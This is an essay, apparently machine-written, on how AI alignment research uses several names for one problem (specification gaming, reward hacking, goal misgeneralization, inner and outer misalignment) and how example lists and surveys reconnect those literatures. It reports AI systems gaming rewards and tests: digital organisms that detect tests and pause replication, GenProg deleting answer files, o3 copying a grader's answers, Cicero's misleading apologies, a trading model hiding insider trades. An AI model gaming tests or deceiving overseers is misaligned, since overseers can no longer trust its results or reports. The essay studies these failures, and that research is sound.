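# Surveys, example lists and wiki glossaries as ways to reconnect split alignment literatures

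## How alignment research came to use several names for one problem, and how to tell whether a tool helped

AI alignment is research on how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Much of the difficulty is in turning an intention into something a machine can use. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function, a piece of code that scores what the agent does. Training then shifts the agent toward whatever scores well, which sometimes isn't what the designer intended.

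OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case of an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress along the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough, and trained the agent on it. The agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

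The boat is a small example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes explains the law in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022, last revised in January 2026). Byrnes writes that if you turn what you want into a reasonable-sounding metric and optimize that, instead of optimizing exactly what you want, you get plenty of the metric but sacrifice everything it left out. The post illustrates this with the story of a Soviet shoe factory that had a limited supply of leather and a bonus based on the number of shoes it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny shoes.

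### One boat, four descriptions

Clark and Amodei described the boat's reward function as misspecified. They referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from the same year whose five problems include reward hacking, which means getting high reward in ways the designers did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, used the same boat in *Specification gaming* (2020), a term for any behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The boat has also served as an example of a fourth description, failure of outer alignment, on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss their work.

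Some of the related terms mark real differences. Reward tampering is interference with the process that computes or delivers the reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of a very advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. They treat tampering as a specification gaming problem, while other authors distinguish it from reward hacking differently.

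Goal misgeneralization is less closely related, because it can happen even when the reward function is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a red "expert" visited them in that order, so following it earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with a red "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, even as its own reward turned negative. It could still navigate well, but it had learned to follow the red agent, which during training had meant visiting the spheres in the right order. The accompanying paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), treats such cases as a kind of robustness failure and contrasts them with specification gaming, where the designer's specification is flawed.

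Outer and inner alignment are an older pair of terms that Byrnes traces to *Risks From Learned Optimization* (2019). Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues that objective. The online essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives a test for cases where an agent that got high reward in training does something competent but unwanted in a different environment. If the original reward function would score that behaviour highly, the failure is an outer one, "also known as reward misspecification"; if the score would be low, it is an inner one, "also known as goal misgeneralization". The boat never left its own game, but its high score makes it an outer failure. The agent that followed the anti-expert into negative reward is a clear inner failure.

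### Byrnes notices

The correspondence was publicly available, but word of it did not spread very far. In spring 2025, Byrnes wrote in *steve2152's Shortform*, a page of brief notes that dates from 2019, that he had realized what he called "outer misalignment" was nearly the same thing as specification gaming, and what he called "inner misalignment" was nearly the same as goal misgeneralization. He had worked with all four terms for years but had never asked how they fitted together.

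One researcher's admission doesn't show how common the lapse is, but Byrnes wrote in both vocabularies. If he could miss the match, a newcomer who searches for one term and never learns that the other exists certainly can. The result is a split literature, meaning two or more bodies of work on one phenomenon that use different names and seldom cite each other.

Byrnes considered dropping the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment because their two senses invite confusion. He applies them to a particular design of agent, in which a learned value function estimates how good each plan is and the agent acts on those estimates. For him, inner alignment means that the estimates agree with the reward the plans eventually bring. Nearly everyone else uses the terms for a picture in which an outside process shapes a whole agent, much as evolution shaped animals. But people who write about goal misgeneralization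 nearly always have that second picture in mind too, so switching to that term would not obviously help, and Byrnes thought the consideration might be "a wash".

Byrnes found "inner" and "outer" the better mental picture, which he counted in favour of keeping them. He credits the researcher Nate Soares with an objection to "misgeneralization": it suggests that the AI is making a mistake by its own standards, when the outcome is bad by the programmer's. A few people have tried to popularize "goal malgeneralization" instead, and Byrnes was inclined to join them. A commenter objected to "inner" and "outer" because the terms suggest that anyone who solves both problems has an aligned AI. The commenter thought that a planner hidden elsewhere in the system could still defeat the designers, though Byrnes considered this unlikely.

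He kept his terms but added a sentence to *The technical alignment problem* telling readers that other authors call the two failures specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The same post warns that "inner" and "outer" have two uses. This is a modest, sensible repair, but it doesn't resolve some hard cases. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, another online essay, imagines a question-answering AI that kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. A list of synonyms won't settle whether to blame the reward function for setting no penalty for kidnapping, or to say that the reward was right for the task of answering questions and the system generalized badly from it.

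### Four kinds of tool, four outcomes

A reconnection tool is anything of this sort that could lead separate bodies of work to share names or citations. Byrnes's sentence did this for one post, and four kinds of tool are meant to do it on a larger scale.

- An example list collects documented cases under one concept and often invites submissions, like the list of around 60 cases behind *Specification gaming*.
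- A tag wiki is a set of forum pages that each define a concept and gather the posts labelled with it; a glossary offers the definitions alone.
- A problem overview is a paper that divides a field into named open problems in order to recruit or direct researchers, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did.
- A broad survey reviews the work of a whole field, typically with the help of a taxonomy, a set of named categories into which the field's problems or methods go.

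To judge any of these tools, we have to look at what authors did afterwards. They may adopt one name for the problem, keep several names but state which terms correspond (a crosswalk), or cite work from the other literatures, whatever name they use. Or they may gain only a new taxonomy.

A taxonomy can easily add terms by accident. The forum post *A misalignment taxonomy* sorted the ways an AI can go wrong, and some readers disagreed with the sorting. One said that "gradient misalignment", which the post files under inner misalignment, was definitely outer. Someone conceded in reply that the placement was not obvious. In another comment, a reader proposed a further kind of inner misalignment that the scheme did not obviously include. Discussion like this can sharpen ideas, but it leaves the next reader with more terms to translate.

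Adopting one name is often not the best outcome, because papers that share a word can seem to be in dialogue while their authors mean different things by it. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) borrows Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for terms that pack several meanings together. One of its examples is "generalization", which can mean doing well on held-out test data, carrying over to a different population, or holding up outside the laboratory. "Alignment" is also used in several senses. *The technical alignment problem* lists three targets that researchers build into the word: doing what a supervisor wants at each moment, sharing the supervisor's values, and sharing the collective values of humanity. *Rigor in AI* (2025) includes "value alignment" among contested terms whose definitions often remain ambiguous or poorly specified. "Reward hacking" may be another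 suitcase word, since researchers dispute whether it covers cheating by a model whose training is over.

A shared name can therefore hide a split better than two names would, because nobody looks for a translation of a word they already know. It can also erase a useful distinction. If everyone called both the boat and the sphere-visiting agent "reward hackers", a designer could no longer tell from the name whether to repair the reward function.

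Two names with a clear crosswalk may do no harm. A reader who knows that "inner misalignment" in Byrnes's sense is roughly "goal misgeneralization" can search for both terms and cite both sets of papers. But the crosswalk has to be accurate, and people on both sides have to come across it. The history of Byrnes's four terms shows that people can go years without doing so.

### Counting citations across a divide

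We can easily check which names papers use by reading them. To check citations, we have to compare the observed number with the number we would expect if authors ignored group membership, because a small group will receive few citations even from authors who have nothing against it.

In an invented example, groups A and B study the same failure under different names, and B writes 40 percent of the papers on it. If A's authors cited without regard to group, about 40 percent of their references to these papers would go to B. If only 10 percent do, the cross-citation ratio is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. A survey covering both groups then appears, and in the following years B's share of those references rises to 20 percent. If B still writes 40 percent of the papers, the ratio has doubled to 0.5, which is half of what it would be if A's authors cited without regard to group.

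Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, write the same idea as a formula:

R = C_AB / E_AB, where E_AB = (N_A / N) × (N_B / N) × C

C_AB is the number of citations from A to B, C is the total number of citations, N_A and N_B are the numbers of papers in each group, and N is the total number of papers. If A has 600 papers and B has 400, with 10,000 citations among them, the expected number of citations from A to B is 0.6 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 2,400. If 6,000 of the citations come from A's papers and 10 percent of those go to B, the observed number is 600, and R is again 0.25.

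The formula assumes that reference lists are about equally long in both groups. If A's papers had made 8,000 of the 10,000 citations, the same 10 percent would be 800 and R would rise to 0.33, even though A's papers would still cite B at the same rate. Using shares of A's references, as in the first version, avoids this problem.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) computed the ratio for citations among papers from language, machine learning and computer vision conferences. For 2022–2024, papers in each community cited their own community about twice as often as expected. Language papers cited vision papers at 0.06 of the expected rate, and vision papers cited language papers at 0.11. Vision papers cited machine learning papers at 1.12 of the expected rate, while machine learning papers cited vision papers at 0.65. Because the ratio can differ depending on which community is citing, one should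 compute it in both directions.

A low ratio is evidence of a split literature only if the papers on both sides concern the same phenomenon, which someone has to establish by reading them. Vision and language researchers, for example, have little reason to cite one another because they mostly work on different problems. Co-citation, in which a third work cites two works together, is another measure of how closely a field connects them.

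Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the larger divide between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics. They gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors on the same side. They counted co-authors because they consider citation data noisy and an imperfect signal of how readers received a work. That concern is fair, since an author can cite a paper without having taken much from it. But co-authorship is a demanding standard for a wiki or a survey, which has helped if people on each side read and use the other side's findings, even if they never write a paper together.

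If the ratio in the invented example does rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the survey did not necessarily cause the rise. The two groups may have been converging anyway. Li and colleagues mapped 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences by the similarity of their text, and found that subfields with clear boundaries in 2000–2009 had blurred into one another by 2020–2024. Closer ties could therefore have followed almost any survey published in between, even one that had no effect. A new kind of AI system might also have drawn both groups to the same experiments. The causation might even run partly backwards, because people are more likely to write a joint survey once the two groups have begun to notice each other.

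A comparison group helps. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) estimates how the emergence of a technical topic affects other fields by comparing the citations of a treatment group of papers with those of a control group, adjusting for the size of each field. In the invented example, we would look for another pair of literatures that started at 0.25 and that no survey covered. If that pair rose to 0.45 over the same years, we could credit the survey with at most about 0.05 of the 0.25 rise, and only if the two pairs had been following similar trends beforehand. If no such pair exists, the papers themselves may provide better evidence, such as an author adopting the survey's wording or citing it alongside the other group's work.

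## Collecting examples under one concept

By early 2018, several people had collected examples of AI systems that satisfied their instructions in ways nobody wanted. Gwern Branwen kept a list on a personal website, Catherine Olsson had another, and Alex Irpan had described a few cases in a blog post on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. That March, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) added examples from digital evolution, a field that breeds simulated creatures and computer programs by mutation and selection. A month later Victoria Krakovna, the first author of DeepMind's later article on specification gaming, merged these lists into one spreadsheet and announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a blog post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong.

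### From scattered lists to one spreadsheet

The first entries came from the existing lists, and anyone can propose more through an online form. Krakovna decides whether each case fits the definition of specification gaming or is only a surprising solution. If it fits, she adds it to the spreadsheet, clarifying or shortening the summary where necessary. Each row has a title, a short description, the original authors and source, a credit to whoever found the example, and a link to a video or picture if there is one.

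The list had 30 examples when it was published. In a later review, Krakovna counted 20 more submitted through the form, and estimated that creating and maintaining the list had taken about 10 hours, or about 12 minutes per example. She gave most of the credit to the people who had found and summarized the cases. She thought the list had caught on because it was "fun, standardized, up-to-date, comprehensive, and collaborative". People posted their favourite examples on Twitter, the common format made the list easy to refer to, and contributors could feel that it was partly theirs.

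A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* that someone other than Krakovna had put in a public code repository by April 2024 has 62 examples, barely more than the 60 or so of April 2020. Fourteen of them trace back to Lehman and colleagues, and ten are credited to Branwen. Only one has a source later than 2019, a 2021 paper in which a simulated cheetah earned a huge reward for speed by making the physics software overflow. Only one is about a language model. Krakovna may have added examples since. If she has not, the list is no longer up to date or comprehensive, because language models have become the field's main subject. Someone was still maintaining the sheet in 2022 or later, since its top line links to a list of goal misgeneralization examples that DeepMind announced that year.

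### Two ways to turn something upside down

Definitions are hard to transfer between fields because they are usually tied to one field's theory. In digital evolution, a fitness function determines which candidates reproduce. In reinforcement learning, a reward adjusts the behaviour of a single agent. A specialist in one field may know little of the other's mathematics, but to recognize an example, they only have to know what the designers wanted, what they measured and what they got.

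Two rows of the list illustrate this. In 2008, Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. Krcah first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures now did almost ten times better but still weren't jumping. They had grown a long pole with a few large blocks on top, and they toppled headfirst so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

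Nine years later, another group used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Readers can see the similarity to Krcah's example without knowing how either system learned, because both groups measured the height of the lowest part of something and it ended up upside down.

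Other examples come from software repair, where GenProg evolves patches for faulty programs. In one experiment, researchers scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many candidates received perfect scores at once, although all of them were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, which led to perfect scores for it and all its peers. In another experiment, the test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list.

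Once a reader has seen that two cases are alike, a repair for one may help with the other. The list includes a 1998 agent that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal but did not punish it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Krakovna and colleagues trace the circling boat to the same cause, which is badly designed reward shaping. Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards along the way, and it can change which behaviour is best unless the extra reward is "potential-based", which means that it has this form:

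F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, Φ measures how promising a situation is, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ is 1, riding five metres closer earns 5 points and riding five metres away loses 5, so a full circle earns nothing. Without the penalty for riding away, the agent would gain 5 points on every lap. The condition comes from a 1999 paper that the list cites for a different example, a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it. A reader who follows that citation will also find the condition that would have removed the bicycle agent's reward for circling.

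The links to original sources are therefore the most useful part of the spreadsheet for reconnecting literatures. The spreadsheet describes every case in one vocabulary and has no column for what the original researchers called the problem, so it isn't a crosswalk. For example, Lehman and colleagues file Krcah's creatures under "misspecified fitness functions", a phrase that would help someone search for similar work, but the spreadsheet's row for the creatures doesn't include it.

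### What counts as gaming

In the original post, Krakovna called specification gaming a "somewhat vague category", meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. In the 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this line is hard to draw. For someone developing learning algorithms, a loophole is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. The article places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues write that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

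Some rows are debatable as a result. In one, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward for a text-generating model, which then learned to write obscene text. This fits the definition, but the model had no loophole to find because the reversed reward directly favored such text. In another row, researchers had deliberately disabled a robot's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. Whether that is a hack or a clever solution depends on what the researchers hoped to learn.

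The list also seems to omit a textbook case. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and was twice as good as the best designs from an earlier paper, although one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The copy of the list has no row for it. Perhaps nobody proposed it, or perhaps Krakovna decided that it didn't belong. The spreadsheet doesn't record rejected cases or reasons, so an outsider cannot tell from it where the boundary lies.

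The evidence is also uneven. One row is based on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back. Another is based on a comment on the website Hacker News. These sources may be good enough for conversation, but a researcher who wanted to cite the cases would need better ones. The list also has no count of the systems that behaved as intended, so readers can't use it to estimate how common specification gaming is.

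### A famous list

Krakovna used the list mainly to persuade people. Fifty loopholes, each obvious only in hindsight, make it much less convincing to say that the designers can just close them, which is how people tend to respond to a single example. LessWrong readers reported using the list in the same way, and one commenter under *Specification gaming examples in AI* called concrete cases a valuable shortcut when explaining safety problems. Another reader found the list great fun but too obvious to be important. Forum authors still link to the post, with three links from 2026.

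*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a brief that introduces specification gaming to a policy audience.

We can't tell from this whether the list changed anyone's research. Most people who link to it on LessWrong already worry about alignment and would probably have found other examples. Since the list draws on digital evolution, better evidence would be researchers in that field adopting the term, or alignment researchers going on to read and cite the evolutionary work. The one good case of this comes from the people who made the lists.

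### The anecdotes and their sequel

Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve stories that researchers had been passing on by word of mouth. They sent a call to digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who contributed a selected anecdote became a co-author. This process is slower than adding a row to a spreadsheet, but it produced first-hand accounts that the people involved had checked.

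It also kept details that a one-line summary loses. The list has an entry on digital organisms that "play dead". In the full story, Charles Ofria wanted to stop organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test by its unchanging inputs and stop replicating there. When Ofria made the inputs match the normal environment, the organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. An engineer designing tests for a system that might behave differently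 under test can learn more from these failed fixes than from the one-line summary.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the 2018 collection, appeared in August 2026. It presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and told first-hand by the scientists involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, some with added details from the people involved. Unlike the 2018 collection, it has an open repository where readers can submit more examples. Its six authors include Krakovna, as well as Lehman and Clune, who led the 2018 collection.

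The two collections share the concept of surprise, which is broader than specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, "unintended debugging" (in which evolution exploits an unknown bug), results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Dharna and colleagues have five overlapping groups. The first covers superhuman play and opens with Move 37. The second covers agents that exploit a score, and the third covers agents that break out of the constraints their designers intended. The fourth covers similar failures in large models trained on internet data, and the fifth covers scientific discovery.

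Because the idea is broader, it groups some cases that readers might not expect to see together. Cicero, a system Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, generally sent messages that matched its plans. When an honest message would have hurt its position, a filter rejected the message and Cicero sent nothing. In the next round it often apologized for not having seen the other player's message in time, and players often forgave it. This arguably satisfied a rule about honesty while defeating its purpose, which would make it specification gaming, but Dharna and colleagues include it among their examples of superhuman play.

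Dharna and colleagues also leave out most staged tests, in which researchers build a scenario to find out whether a model will misbehave. In one such test, a model acting as a stock trader in a simulated company traded on inside information and then tried to hide this. The collection concentrates instead on behaviour that surprised people who were studying something else. That focus is reasonable given its subject, and it avoids the complaint that an experimenter led the system into misbehaving. But many researchers now study deception through staged tests, so the collection does less to connect their work with the older cases.

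*AI Finds A Way* connects the vocabularies of the separate literatures. Its section on failures introduces reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming" and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2020 DeepMind article. In 2018, Lehman and Clune had classified such cases as misspecified fitness functions. By 2026 they were using the same name as reinforcement learning researchers and citing their papers, although the section's heading uses "reward hacking" rather than "specification gaming", the term Krakovna had popularized.

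The list may have contributed to this, since it had combined the two sets of cases eight years earlier. But Lehman and Clune were already working at Uber AI Labs in 2018, so they were hardly isolated from the rest of machine learning. A paper by six well-connected people also can't show that digital evolution as a field has changed its vocabulary.

Researchers who share the term "specification gaming" still disagree about its subcategories. In the Atari game Q*bert, an evolutionary algorithm found a bug that made the platforms blink and earned it close to a million points. Lehman and colleagues classed this as unintended debugging. Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming, but her review of the list called it reward tampering because the fault was in the game's implementation of the reward rather than its design. The 2020 article treated exploiting simulator bugs as a class of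 specification gaming and reserved "tampering" for cases like a traffic system that nudges its users to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction without using the word "tampering". They separate flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from badly constrained environments, which designers fix by repairing bugs or adding rules, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. Anyone looking for earlier work on bugs like the one in Q*bert still has to search under several names.

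### A second list, and a name that changed

In October 2022, DeepMind (2022) used the same method for goal misgeneralization. In the post that described the agent following the "anti-expert", DeepMind also announced a public spreadsheet of such cases and invited readers to submit their own.

Examples of goal misgeneralization are harder to collect than examples of specification gaming, because recognizing them requires knowing what happened in training as well as comparing a score with an intention. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues set three requirements for an example. The system must do well in training and badly in a new situation, it must visibly keep its abilities there, and it must perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly, so that observers can attribute a goal to it.

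One of their five examples is a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they destroy any monster that runs into the agent. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes mostly avoided this mistake because its training had included time without monsters. A summary that mentioned only the useless shields would leave readers unsure whether the reward was at fault.

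Krakovna has turned the distinction into a quiz with two questions: was the training data incorrect, and is the system acting competently towards a goal? If the system is competent, the failure is specification gaming when the data was incorrect and goal misgeneralization when it was correct. If the data was correct but the system is not competent, the failure is capability misgeneralization, as when Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down and it just got stuck.

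The quiz works well on games, where anyone can read the reward function, but it is less decisive for language models. OpenAI used human ratings to train InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model sometimes gave informative answers to harmful questions. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the right label for this behavior depends on how the human raters would have reacted to a polite refusal. It is goal misgeneralization if they would have preferred the refusal, and specification gaming if they would have marked it down. The post predicts that sorting examples this way will become harder as systems grow more complicated.

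Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

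Langosco and colleagues called this an "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper. In a footnote to the current version, from the proceedings of a 2022 conference, they give the old term and credit Shah and colleagues with the new one. Shah and colleagues in turn cite the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. This outcome is close to ideal because the two groups share a term and cite each other, and the footnote helps readers who know only the old term.

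The two papers still define goal misgeneralization differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward in the new environment. Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, they would call it a capability failure. They state this difference in their paper, so the shared name need not mislead its readers.

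The spreadsheet probably had little to do with the change, since the footnote credits a paper and the conference took place before DeepMind announced its list. It seems to have been enough that two groups working on the same problem read each other's work and one gave up its term.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still uses the new name as the established term, and proposes a remedy. Suppose one training level in a thousand puts CoinRun's coin somewhere other than the far end. An agent that always runs right loses almost nothing on average, so ordinary training for the highest expected score may not correct this behavior. The alternative is to minimize the agent's worst regret, which is its largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level. The rare level then matters a great deal, because the agent misses the coin there. The paper proves that goal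 misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes expected score, but not training that approximately minimizes worst regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

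## What happened to the names specification gaming and reward hacking

When Krakovna published the list in 2018, researchers already called much of the behavior in it "reward hacking". The list gave "specification gaming" dozens of memorable examples, and the 2020 DeepMind article by Krakovna and colleagues gave it a definition that other authors could cite. If a popular list can unite a field's vocabulary, the effect should be visible by now in what researchers write.

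### Eleven recent works

"Reward hacking" seems to be the more common name in recent work. Even *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, uses it as a section heading. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents software that looks for it in agents that play games and control simulated robots. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often language models with access to software tools exploit weaknesses in a test. A general text, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls reward hacking a practical daily issue. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent incidents for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

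Organisations that test models also use the term "reward hacking". *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found in its own tests. In late 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a page on models that cheat in evaluations. The page uses "reward hacking" for the problem in training and "cheating" for the problem in evaluations.

Other papers still use the term "specification gaming". Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for it in eight settings. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot that learned to hide dirt. *The Troy Moment* (2026), on how AI agents respond to impossible tasks, gives "specification gaming" and "reward hacking"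 a single definition. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, treats them as related concepts with separate origins.

| Work | Date | Preferred name | Stated link between the names | Meaning | Cites Krakovna et al. (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | June 2025 | Reward hacking | None | Any way a model cheats on a task | Not by name |
| Shihab and colleagues | July 2025 | Reward hacking | Synonyms, but also whole and part | An agent exploits flaws in its reward function, against the designer's goals | Yes |
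| NIST | November 2025 | Reward hacking (training), cheating (tests) | None | Training leads a model to unintended solutions that earn high reward | Not by name |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | May 2026 | Specification gaming | "Sometimes called reward hacking" | An action that developers or users did not intend scores highly on an evaluation function | Yes |
| Thaman | May 2026 | Reward hacking | Specification gaming is broader | An agent gets high reward by exploiting the evaluation process | Yes |
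| Parris | May 2026 | Neither | Related but separate | Gaming satisfies the letter of an objective; hacking exploits a flawed reward function | Yes |
| Dharna and colleagues | August 2026 | Reward hacking | Synonyms | An agent finds an effective but unintended way to get reward | Yes |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | August 2026 | Reward hacking | Both in one heading | An agent exploits a loophole in the reward function | Yes |
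| *The Troy Moment* | September 2026 | Neither | One definition for both | An agent optimizes the measured objective in a way that violates the intended one | Yes |
| Rogero | September 2026 | Reward hacking | None | An AI pursues an unexpected, undesirable strategy that scores highly | Yes |
| Osei | October 2026 | Specification gaming | Both in one heading | An agent exploits a literal reward specification, against the designer's intent | Yes |

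This sample is small and not random. It over-represents authors who discuss both names, who are more likely than others to know the 2020 article, so we can't use the nine citations in eleven works to estimate how often the whole field cites it.

Still, only two of the nine works that cite the article prefer the term "specification gaming". Authors often take examples from it and call them "reward hacking". Rogero does this with the circling boat and with a digital claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball. The practice is older than the sample. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites Krakovna's original list as a catalogue of "many examples of reward hacking".

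Some usage may have shifted from "specification gaming" to "reward hacking". Anthropic (2024), maker of the AI model Claude, used "specification gaming" to describe a model that satisfies the letter of its training but not necessarily the spirit. By 2025 it was using "reward hacking" to explain misbehaviour in its own models.

This literature is not badly split in its names and citations. Four of the eleven works state that the two names are synonyms or define them together, and three more put both in a heading, so a newcomer who learns one name should have little trouble finding the other. Readers who follow the references will usually reach the same 2020 article.

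### One citation, incompatible meanings

These authors don't all mean the same thing. Shihab and colleagues write that reward hacking is "also known as specification gaming", and cite the 2020 article. But they then contradict this by dividing reward hacking into six categories, only one of which is specification gaming. The other five are reward tampering, proxy optimization, objective misalignment, "exploitation patterns", and wireheading, in which an agent modifies its own reward processing.

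The paper classes physics glitches as exploitation patterns, but the article it cites counts simulator bugs as specification gaming. The paper reports reward hacking in 21.3 percent of the 2,156 training episodes that its experts labelled. A reader who took "reward hacking" as a synonym for "specification gaming" would quote this figure as a rate of specification gaming.

Their reference to the article is also wrong. It lists five authors, three of whom did not write the article, and omits seven who did. Someone on the team may still have read it, but a citation count would give this reference the same weight as a careful discussion.

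In May 2026, Thaman released a paper within days of one by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Both papers test finished language models and cite the 2020 article. Thaman chooses "reward hacking" to emphasize exploits that target a reward or measurement mechanism, and regards specification gaming as the broader phenomenon. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues associate reward hacking with training, and call such behavior in finished models "deployment-time specification gaming".

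One of Thaman's tasks asks a model to find matching identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found the grader's precomputed answers in a file and copied them in two steps. Thaman counts this as reward hacking, but under the other paper's terms it is specification gaming.

The two papers also measure different behaviour. Thaman's categories all concern the test itself, such as leaked answers and altered scoring code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include a customer service agent that can send its rating link more often to friendly customers than to angry ones, and a sales agent that can log an invalid sale to reach its quota. A model could do well on one set of tests and badly on the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns against combining such behaviours into a single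 rate, because "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms.

Rogero uses "reward hacking" most broadly, arguing that it doesn't require reinforcement learning. In the report's example, models trained on labelled chest scans to identify pneumonia learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the labels were correct, Krakovna's two-question quiz would rule out specification gaming and point to some form of misgeneralization. This broad use of "reward hacking" starts to include a failure that DeepMind names and lists separately.

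One article can support all these uses because its definition is broader than its best-known examples. The definition refers only to an objective and its literal specification, so it can cover a prompt or a sales quota as well as a reward function. But the boat and the Lego-flipping robot arm both learned their behavior from reward during training. Readers can therefore form different concepts depending on whether they rely on the definition or the examples, and still cite the article in good faith.

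### A formal definition with two titles

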